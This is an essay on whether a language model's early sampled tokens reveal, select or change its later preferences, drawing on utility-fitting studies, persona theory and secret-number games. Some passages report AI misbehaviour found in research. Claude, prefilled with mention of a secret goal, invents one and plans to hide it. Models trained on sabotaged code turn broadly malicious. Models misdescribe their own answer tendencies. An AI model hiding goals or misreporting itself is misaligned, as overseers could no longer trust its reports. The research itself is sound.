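# How a language model's early sampled choices shape its later preferences

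## How a language model produces a run, and what a preference is in one

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes how likely each candidate for the next piece is, a random draw based on those probabilities picks one, and the chosen piece is added to the model's input. Later answers therefore depend on earlier ones that were partly due to chance. Researchers disagree about whether an early answer expresses a preference the model already had or helps create one.

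In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3, four leading models of late 2025, for their favourite animal. He asked each model ten times, always in a new chat with the earlier ones unsaved. The models answered "octopus" 37 times out of 40. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok gave that answer every time, while Gemini gave it seven times and said "dolphin" the other three.

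Schwitzgebel then opened twelve more chats, three per model, and first asked for the model's *second* favourite. The answer was again octopus in eleven chats, and crows in one Claude chat. The next question asked for the favourite, and eight of the twelve answers were crows, ravens or the corvid family as a whole. One answer was an owl and another was a humpback whale. The remaining two were octopus, one from the Claude chat that had put crows second and one from a Gemini chat that had already put octopus second.

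In the remaining ten chats, the model ranked the octopus second and some other animal first. In each, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if the question about its favourite had come first. All ten answers were no or probably not. In eight, the model kept the favourite it had just named. In the other two, Gemini switched to humans and ChatGPT said it had no fixed preferences. Schwitzgebel also asked how often the model would name the octopus as its favourite. Grok and ChatGPT estimated 0% or close to it, Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini's were 0% in one chat and 30% in another. In the fresh chats, the models had named the octopus 70% to 100% of the time.

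The samples are small, so ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, though not with one near zero. Part of the result is also nearly forced, because once "octopus" is in the chat as the second favourite, any coherent continuation has to put something else first. That doesn't explain why the models put the octopus second at all, or why they then denied the answer they reliably give when asked in the other order. ChatGPT and Grok did the same with mint chocolate chip when asked about ice cream, while Claude and Gemini were less consistent.

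Schwitzgebel was building on *AI loves octopuses*, a larger survey in which Sean Harrington asked 22 models from five companies for their favourite animal, 113 times each. Of the 2,486 answers, 37% were octopus, 24% dolphin and 12% dog. Harrington guesses that octopus had a smaller share than in Schwitzgebel's results (37 out of 40, or 92.5%) because the survey covered a wider range of models and used a programming interface, without the hidden instructions that chat products add. Individual models were often much more uniform than the pooled figures suggest. Grok 3, for example, almost always answered tiger.

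### From a prompt to a text

A run is one continuous generation by a model from a given prompt, including its reasoning, actions and replies. The units of a run are tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

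$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Only the temperature differs between the columns below.

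| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest score, and a high one spreads it out.

The sampler then draws a token. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. At temperature 1, the segment for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.637, and the segment for escalating runs from 0.637 to 0.839. If the number is 0.60, the agent looks up the order. If it is 0.70, the agent escalates, even if the customer and the complaint are the same. A sampled choice is a token, answer or action picked by this kind of draw.

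The sampler then appends the token to the input, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. If two runs differ in one token, their inputs differ from then on, and so do the probabilities for everything that follows. In an agent that uses tools, the difference can spread further, because a different token may lead to a different tool call, which adds different information to the input. This dependence of a model's later output on its own earlier output is usually called self-conditioning.

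The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its steps. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard form, for a prompt $x$ and a reply of $H$ tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, and the product shrinks fast as the run gets longer. A particular 1,000-token reply would come up only about once in 23,000 tries even if every token had a 99% chance when it was sampled, so nearly all long runs will never recur word for word. Their substance can still recur, as when thirty Claude, ChatGPT and Grok chats praise the octopus in different words but all choose it.

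As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, so the choice of token is no longer deliberately random. Runs can still fork by accident, though, and the same prompt often gives different texts. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open model from the Qwen family and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". They differed because of server load. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds up numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. With software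 that removes this effect, all 1,000 texts were the same.

### What stays fixed and what changes

The weights, the billions of learned numbers that define the model, stay the same throughout a run. Hydari and Iqbal explain that each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector of output weights, and the token's score depends on how well that vector lines up with a vector the model computes from the current text. So "crow" can score low in one place and high a few lines later, even though no weight has changed.

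The context changes during a run. It consists of the prompt, any instructions, the user's messages, what tools have returned, and the model's own output so far. Models also cache intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, but the weights and the tokens fully determine what the cache holds. The only trace of the random number is the token it picked. When Schwitzgebel asked his second question, the context contained the word "octopus" but no record of how likely the alternatives had been.

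Training sets the weights beforehand, in two phases. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) contrasts this phase, in which the preceding text comes from the training documents, with generation, in which the model conditions on its own output. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on more specific data. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) describes this sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning as the prevailing one. Post-training usually also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

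Prefill is text that someone else places at the start of a model's reply, which the model then continues as its own. In the example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, the developer writes the opening of an answer about a favourite colour, up to the words "it would be green because", and Claude supplies the reason. A model computes the same probabilities from a given string of tokens whoever wrote them, so prefill is a useful way to plant a choice that the model never sampled and see what follows.

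The newest commercial models increasingly prevent experimenters from writing the start of a model's reply (prefill) or varying the randomness of its sampling (temperature). Anthropic's release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026), record that Claude Opus 4.6 dropped support for prefill in February 2026, and that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default. Claude Fable 5.1 also returns an error on prefill, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. Experimenters who need either control have to use other models, chiefly open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

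### Preference and utility

"Preference" can have a thin meaning that commits nobody to a claim about what a model wants or feels. In a given context $c$, a model prefers option A to option B if it is more likely to pick A than B, and the strength of the preference is the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(B \mid c)}$$

If the log-odds of A over B are zero, the model has no preference between them, and if they are positive, it favours A. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the probabilities directly. Armstrong (2026) does this in *Written Once, Read Differently* with pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong writes in "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measures the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" on the second question. The two versions of the conversation differ in only one token, so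 any gap between the two measurements is the effect of that token. With a closed model, the researcher often has to ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Schwitzgebel and Harrington did.

The other way to learn about a preference is to ask for a description of it. Research on human welfare has long used both verbal reports and choices, a tradition on which *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) draws in testing language models. The two can come apart badly. Grok's choices in fresh chats put the octopus first ten times out of ten, and its reports in the later chats put the chance of that at nil. (A model's stated *reasons* for a choice are a further kind of report, with experiments of their own.)

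A utility function requires much more than a preference in one context. It assigns a single number to each option, so that an agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, for example, an agent that ranks crows at least as high as octopuses, and octopuses at least as high as dolphins, also ranks crows at least as high as dolphins. For one function to describe the agent across many situations, the agent's ranking must also stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question.

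Within one fixed context, the first two conditions hold automatically, because the model's probabilities are numbers and numbers always have a complete and transitive order. (Economists can derive the same softmax formula from fixed utilities plus noise, in what they call a random utility model.) The conditions become a real test when an experimenter asks "crow or octopus?", "octopus or dolphin?" and "dolphin or crow?" in three separate prompts. Each prompt is a new context, so the answers can form a cycle.

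Stability is harder to judge because it depends on which changes count as irrelevant. When Harrington asked for the "most likeable" animal instead of the favourite, 94% of the answers were dogs, but that is a different question and may deserve a different answer. Other cases look more like instability. Harrington found that asking which animal the model *thinks* is the best, greatest or most wonderful, instead of which one *is*, raised the share of octopuses by 19 percentage points on average. A reader of the survey gave the model Kimi K2 a piece of dialogue in which a character has to name a favourite animal. 17 of 20 answers were cats when the character was called Kimi, and 18 of 20 were dogs when the character was called Brad. The comparison is rough because the reader varied the first prompt a little between tries. A settled taste in animals should not depend that much on a name, but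 the model may have been supplying Brad's taste instead of its own.

### The question and four answers to it

Schwitzgebel ends with a puzzle about what "you" refers to in "would you have chosen the octopus?" Perhaps the opening question about a second favourite created an interlocutor that really does rank crows first. If so, an accurate reply would have been that this interlocutor would not have existed had the questions come in the other order, and that a different one, which preferred octopuses, would have answered. If the interlocutor existed before the first question, its denial that it would have chosen the octopus was false. The models' replies were inaccurate either way, but the same puzzle arises in any run where an early choice affects a later one. It is unclear whose preferences, if anyone's, the run displays, and whether the early sampled choice reveals, selects or changes them.

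On the fixed-utility view, a run expresses, with some noise, preferences that existed before its first token. On the random-draw view, early sampling selects one of many possible agents, whose preferences then stay fixed for the rest of the run. On the chain view, each sampled choice changes the agent that makes the next one, so a run is a succession of agents. On the no-agent view, a run is a series of context-dependent probabilities, and describing it in terms of an agent with utilities adds nothing.

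## The view that one run is one agent with fixed utilities

On the fixed-utility view, if a model picks the crow in one run and the octopus in the next, its utilities for the two animals haven't changed between runs, but they are close enough that chance decides the choice. Psychologists and economists formalized this idea as the random utility model, which they developed to describe people.

### Fixed values plus noise

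In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed average value for a chooser, and that every comparison adds a random error to it. The chooser takes whichever option comes out higher on that occasion. Thurstone's errors followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, and Duncan Luce in 1959, worked with a logistic formula, which corresponds to errors from a slightly skewed distribution called the Gumbel:

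$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the fixed utilities of the two options. Only their difference matters, and it equals both the log-odds of A over B and the strength of the preference.

Suppose a coding agent can write a small tool in Python, Go or Rust, with utilities of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5. It picks Python over Go 69% of the time and Go over Rust 67% of the time. The utility gaps add up (0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5), so it must pick Python over Rust 82% of the time. If a researcher measured 55% instead, the fixed-utility model would be wrong about this agent.

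Single answers are much weaker evidence. With these utilities, three separate questions produce a cycle, such as Python over Go, Go over Rust and Rust over Python, about 17% of the time. An agent with fixed values can therefore look incoherent if it answers each question only once.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampling a token exactly follows a random utility model, in which the raw scores are the utilities and the temperature sets the size of the Gumbel noise.

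### How well models' choices fit

The best-known evidence that models have stable utilities comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders and generally asked each question ten times. They then fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a variance. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, but the model has only 1,000 numbers to fit, so a good fit is far from guaranteed.

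The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

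The basic result holds up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

Models sometimes choose the option in a particular position regardless of what it is, which seems to count against this view. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders,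 which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, also made the utilities fit much better.

Buchanan and Foster tested something close to this with financial portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). They showed seven open-weight models every pair in both orders and counted a choice as decided by position if the model picked the same slot both times. The preference strengths below are average log-odds, corrected for position.

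| Pair of portfolios | Decided by position | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly better | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return, but higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal fitted utility | 42% | 1.8 |

Each row covers 1,260 comparisons. A small push should matter only when the options are nearly balanced, and the rows fit that pattern. But the bottom row also shows a flaw in the fitted utilities. If the models had really valued the options equally, the strength of preference would have been close to zero. Instead, it was 1.8 in log-odds, which means choosing one option about 86% of the time. The researchers' utility function, which subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return, must leave out something that affects the choices.

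In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained simple readouts of the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They found a direction in that activity that tracks the model's preferences as they shift across prompts and situations. This supports the idea that preferences are something real inside the model. It gives less support to the claim that they are fixed, because the paper starts from the observation that a model can adopt personas with radically different preferences.

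### Why an early choice can change behaviour without changing utilities

A couple can't decide between green and blue for their living room, so they toss a coin and get green. After painting three walls, they would both insist on green for the fourth. Their taste in colours may not have changed, but a blue wall would now clash with the others, and repainting everything would take them a weekend.

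The same thing can happen to a coding agent. Suppose Python and Go have equal utility for a task, and the agent draws Python. Six hundred lines later, staying with Python means finishing the tool, while switching to Go means starting again. If the switching cost is $c$, the probability of staying is

$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{Python}} - u_{\text{Go}} + c)}}$$

With equal utilities and a penalty of 3 for switching, the agent stays 95% of the time. Someone who compared only the start and end of the run would see indifference turn into a strong preference, even though no utility had changed. The agent assigns utilities to outcomes, such as having a working tool by tonight, and its early choice changed which outcome each option leads to.

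An early choice of Python is also some evidence that Python suits the task, because the step that made the choice may have responded to a good reason that never made it into the text. People rely on their past choices in the same way, as when someone finds a restaurant booking in their diary, can't remember why they chose the place, and goes anyway. If two options are equally likely to be better beforehand, and a chooser picks the better one 80% of the time, then the option it picks is 80% likely to be the better one. A random choice is no evidence of quality, but the context usually doesn't show which choices were random.

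An agent with fixed utilities can also have a fixed preference for giving consistent answers. That preference could easily outweigh a small difference in utility between an octopus and a crow, which may be why models in Schwitzgebel's chats rarely put the octopus first once they had put it second.

If these explanations are right, a model should favor its early choice less when switching takes no extra work, and less still when it learns that the choice was random. If it still favors that choice after both changes, neither the work of switching nor the information in the choice can explain why.

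### What would count against the view

If a defender of this view can invent a new utility penalty to explain each awkward result, no result can refute the view. In the extreme case, utilities attach to whole histories, so an option's value can depend on everything that came before it, and any behaviour fits. If each possible next token in every context is given a utility equal to the logarithm of its probability, the random utility formula at temperature 1 returns exactly the model's own probabilities. This works even for a model with random, untrained weights, and it would work for one whose preferences reversed with every line.

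Buchanan and Foster's proof is just as general, since its scores may change with the context. They therefore treat the usual conditions for stable preferences as restrictions to test, "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make the same point in *Incoherent Values?*, observing that philosophers often consider utility representations easy to obtain.

For a single run, the restriction that matters most is that utilities attach to outcomes and stay the same whatever the model has written so far. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be two versions of a run that differ only in an early sampled choice, and let C and D be two later options. If the early choice has made no difference to the costs of C and D, to what they lead to or to the information about them, the view requires that

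$$\log \frac{P(C \mid h_A)}{P(D \mid h_A)} = \log \frac{P(C \mid h_B)}{P(D \mid h_B)}$$

Utilities over whole histories never have to satisfy this equation. Utilities over outcomes do, so an experiment can refute them.

Mazeika and colleagues came fairly close to such an experiment when they asked their preference questions after increasingly long stretches of software-engineering material. They tracked GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes over ten checkpoints and found very little drift. This suggests that a longer context alone does not move a model's values much. But the material was unrelated to the outcomes, so the experiment does not show what effect a relevant earlier choice would have.

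Other researchers have tested further restrictions, with mixed results. One is that improving an option should not make it less attractive. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of the *Utility Engineering* outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They had the model being tested choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A comparison passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

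| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These are poor scores for models whose preferences are supposed to be coherent, and the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, because a model fails if it makes even one fewer choice out of 20 at any step, but a model can also pass by always rejecting all seven versions. The gain from reasoning is probably the more reliable finding, since the scoring was the same with and without reasoning.

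Luce's formula also implies that adding a bad option should not change the odds between two good ones. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, and the odds between the original two changed in all twelve models they tested, including closed ones such as GPT-4o. On their index, where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17%. The models' rankings were much more stable. When two comparisons among three portfolios implied the result of the third, the third agreed at least 86% of the time in every model, and always in four of them. So the evidence for a fixed order of preference is considerably better than the evidence for fixed utilities, which must also capture how strong each preference is.

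If utilities guide a whole run, a model should also do better work for outcomes it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges then compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

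Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they had not already been doing their best. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the money would go to something harmful. A defender can still hold the narrower view that the utilities govern choices between outcomes but not effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite some support for this from Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

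*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to *Utility Engineering*. The researchers gave five models the same kind of choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Across 50 outcomes, the rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so saving lives reliably came above receiving money, and money above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

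The 2.47 figure somewhat overstates the instability, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest. Still, noise can't explain most of Trhlik and colleagues' findings. In a companion experiment on how models rank countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%.

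A defender can say that a model writing a Reddit post is guessing what the post's author or readers would prefer. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's own preferences or its guess about what the user expects. The task stays the same throughout a run, so the result is stronger evidence against one utility function for the whole model than against one for each run. But the model's own writing is also context. If the words "Reddit post" can shift an exchange rate, a paragraph the model has just written might also shift it partway through a run.

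### Strong and weak preferences

In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham quotes a distinction between strong and weak preferences from Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers behind the work on persona-dependent preferences. Strong preferences "persist across reasonable variations in context, wording, and framing". Weak ones are tendencies that show up in averages over many trials but flip under different conditions. After a year of trying to extract utility functions from language models, Nottingham doubts that they are a helpful way to think about the models' behaviour. Preferences often depend closely on the earlier context and the exact prompt, and sampling is random even when both are held constant.

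The randomness is a weak objection, because the random utility model includes a noise term to account for it. The dependence on context is more serious, but a defender can reasonably reply that a weak preference may just be a small difference between two fixed utilities. If an agent picks Python over Go 69% of the time, its preference shows up only in averages, and a small change in context can reverse it. The portfolio results support this reply, since position never decided a choice when one option was clearly better. On this view, the favourite animal changed with the order of the questions or the name of a character because the competing animals had nearly equal utilities.

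This reply commits the defender to predicting that large gaps in utility will hold up under every irrelevant change. If a model strongly prefers A in one context and strongly prefers B in another, a small gap can't explain the reversal. The defender then has to name a relevant difference between the contexts, preferably before seeing the result. Otherwise, the defender is moving back towards assigning utilities to whole histories.

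Another problem is that most of this evidence comes from the start of a run. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each preference independently, and Buchanan and Foster put every question in a separate session so that earlier questions could not affect the answer. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), who compared the principles that commercial models endorse with their choices in concrete cases in *Alignment Revisited*, explain that a fresh chat matters because a model often tries to stay consistent with its earlier answer in the same chat. Separate chats make sense for measuring the preferences a model starts with, but they remove the influence of earlier answers, which could show whether those preferences stay fixed.

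In one check, Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the position bias grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the log-odds scale, and in Qwen 3 8B it also reversed direction. The models became more sensitive to the portfolios' returns as well, but the bias grew faster. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may have introduced a new dependence on the path taken, or may have rationalised the bias. In the test by Ajayi and colleagues, however, reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' choices more orderly, so its effect may depend on the model or the task.

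## The view that a run begins by drawing one agent from many

When Kimi K2 chose dogs for a character called Brad, it may have been expressing Brad's taste instead of its own. The random-draw view extends that explanation to every run. On this view, a model can write as any of a huge number of characters, each with settled preferences, and the prompt and first few sampled tokens determine which one it writes as. If two runs of the same prompt end in different choices, different characters made them, and neither character's preferences changed.

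### Characters and the model that writes them

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing roles. A hidden prompt introduces the chatbot, for example as a friendly assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as someone who fits the introduction would. Shanahan and his colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the sampling loop, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear when the loop runs. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, but a character can at least appear to have them. A question about a favourite animal therefore has no answer for the model, though it may have one for a particular assistant character.

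Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is more like an improviser than an actor with a scripted part, because it doesn't commit to one well-defined character in advance. At each point it has what they call a superposition, a probability distribution over all the characters who could have produced the text so far, and each new token makes some of them less likely. This view is looser than saying that a run draws one agent at the start and keeps it, because the choice is narrowed over many tokens and may never settle on one character.

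### What post-training does to the choice

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, and each post-training example is then evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each example raises the probability of hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given the answer it contains, and lowers the probability of the others.

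This view explains why a model trained to slip security holes into code that users requested in good faith may start talking about harming people in unrelated conversations. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training raises the probability of a malicious Assistant. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it isn't evidence of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly harmful.

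Post-training leaves a distribution over characters rather than a single one. Marks and colleagues expect chance and context to still affect which version of the Assistant a run simulates, and a prefill can bring out an unusual one. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and prefilled the start of its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its "secret goal of". Claude continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover, and then planned how to hide it. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. More likely, the prefill implied an AI with a secret goal, and the model supplied one that fit such an AI.

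Another of their experiments fits this view less neatly. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and assign one task for heads and another for tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed. In one version, heads meant a problem about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions, half with the sides swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the model before post-training mostly stayed near 50%.

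The Assistant hadn't written anything in these texts, so its preferences were affecting text attributed to someone else. One explanation that Marks and colleagues consider is that post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in every character the model writes. A run could then still begin by drawing one agent from many, but the candidates would share many of their preferences, which is close to the fixed-utility view.

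### How one choice changes the odds

The random-draw view has a simple mathematical form, called a mixture. Let $h$ be the text so far, $x$ a possible next choice, and $k$ one of the characters. Then

$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\,P(x \mid k, h)$$

The probability of the next choice is an average over the characters, and the weight of each character depends on how well it fits the text. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

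$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{P(k)\,P(h \mid k)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(h \mid j)}$$

A language model outputs the left-hand side of the first equation directly. The formula doesn't imply that the network contains a list of characters, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

Suppose a model is writing about an investor who chooses between a safe fund and a risky one every month. The opening fits two characters equally well: a cautious one who picks the safe fund with probability 0.9, and a bold one who picks it with probability 0.2. These probabilities never change. The first choice is therefore safe with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

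If the sampler draws "safe", the cautious investor becomes the better explanation of the text:

$$P(\text{cautious} \mid \text{safe}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

The second choice is then safe with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77. After a risky first choice, the cautious investor's weight drops to 0.11, and the second choice is safe with probability 0.28.

| Choices so far | Weight of the cautious investor | Probability that the next choice is safe |
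|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Safe | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Risky | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| One safe, one risky | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Two safe | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Five safe | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

Averaged over runs, the second choice is still safe 55% of the time, because 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.28 ≈ 0.55. Counting only second choices would therefore hide the effect of the first. Within a run that effect is large, and after five safe choices in a row the model is effectively writing as the cautious investor.

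The random-draw view predicts that an early random choice has a large effect if training has spread the weight across several characters, and a small one if a single character has nearly all of it. If post-training had given the cautious investor 99% of the weight, for example, the first choice would be safe with probability 0.89, and a risky first choice would lower the probability of a safe second choice only to 0.85.

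### Twenty questions

If a run drew its agent before the first token and then kept it, something would have to store the result. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that nothing does. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks some yes/no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which it couldn't do if it had picked one at the start.

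Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a stricter version with a secret number. The model plays at temperature zero until the user asks for the number, and only its reply is sampled at a higher temperature. All the games therefore reach the final question with the same text and the same internal state. If one game ends in 3 and another in 7, the difference must have arisen in the final draw. The model may well lean towards 7 before it answers, but that lean is the same in every game.

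Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. An honest player with a secret number from 1 to 10 says yes to exactly one of the ten possible guesses, so the ten probabilities of a yes must add up to 1, even if each guess is tested in its own set of games. Huang and colleagues tried every guess 200 times on 17 models, and the total was below 0.05 for 11 of them. These models almost always said no, perhaps because any single guess is usually wrong.

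The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, and answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of games. The close total was probably a coincidence, since it was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. Reasoning models did no better as a group, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The reply in which the model states that it has thought of a number was a fixed sentence, so they could not first write one down in their reasoning.

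Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. In 86.5% of games, its answers eventually ruled out every object in the set. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the researchers told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, so the lack of a secret object can't fully explain the contradictions. Much of the failure must have come from errors in comparing objects.

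*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses side questions that are more informative about a single game. Each model secretly chose one of ten items. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so the question didn't affect the main game. When the items were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns, and at least once in every game. However, a separate model acting as judge found no contradictions in GPT-4o's visible answers.

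Luo and colleagues interpret this as a drifting internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the side question is new text, so the answer shows only what the model favours after reading it, and there may have been no earlier belief to drift. The objection seems right, but it doesn't support the idea of a hidden draw. If the model had stored one item and could report it, the copies would have kept returning that item.

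A model can learn to report its choice more consistently. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to stay close to its first answer, which reduced changes in its reported choice from 37% of turns to 14%. The model still contradicted itself in every game, as it had before training, so a stable report of a choice doesn't guarantee behaviour that fits it.

The simplest fix is for the chatbot to write the secret down. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a hidden monologue in which the chatbot records its object, and many newer models have private reasoning that could serve this purpose. But the problem persists. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (November 2026) argues that chat and voice assistants cannot host bulls and cows, a game about guessing a secret number, and proposes a procedure for committing to the number.

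These results rule out the most literal form of the random-draw view, in which each run starts with a different hidden agent before the first token appears. A random draw leaves no trace except the token it picks, so the early tokens must determine the agent, and the selection can persist only through the text.

### Pólya's urn and de Finetti's theorem

The random-draw view is therefore uncomfortably similar to the chain view, in which each choice changes the agent making it. Two classic results in probability show how similar the two views are.

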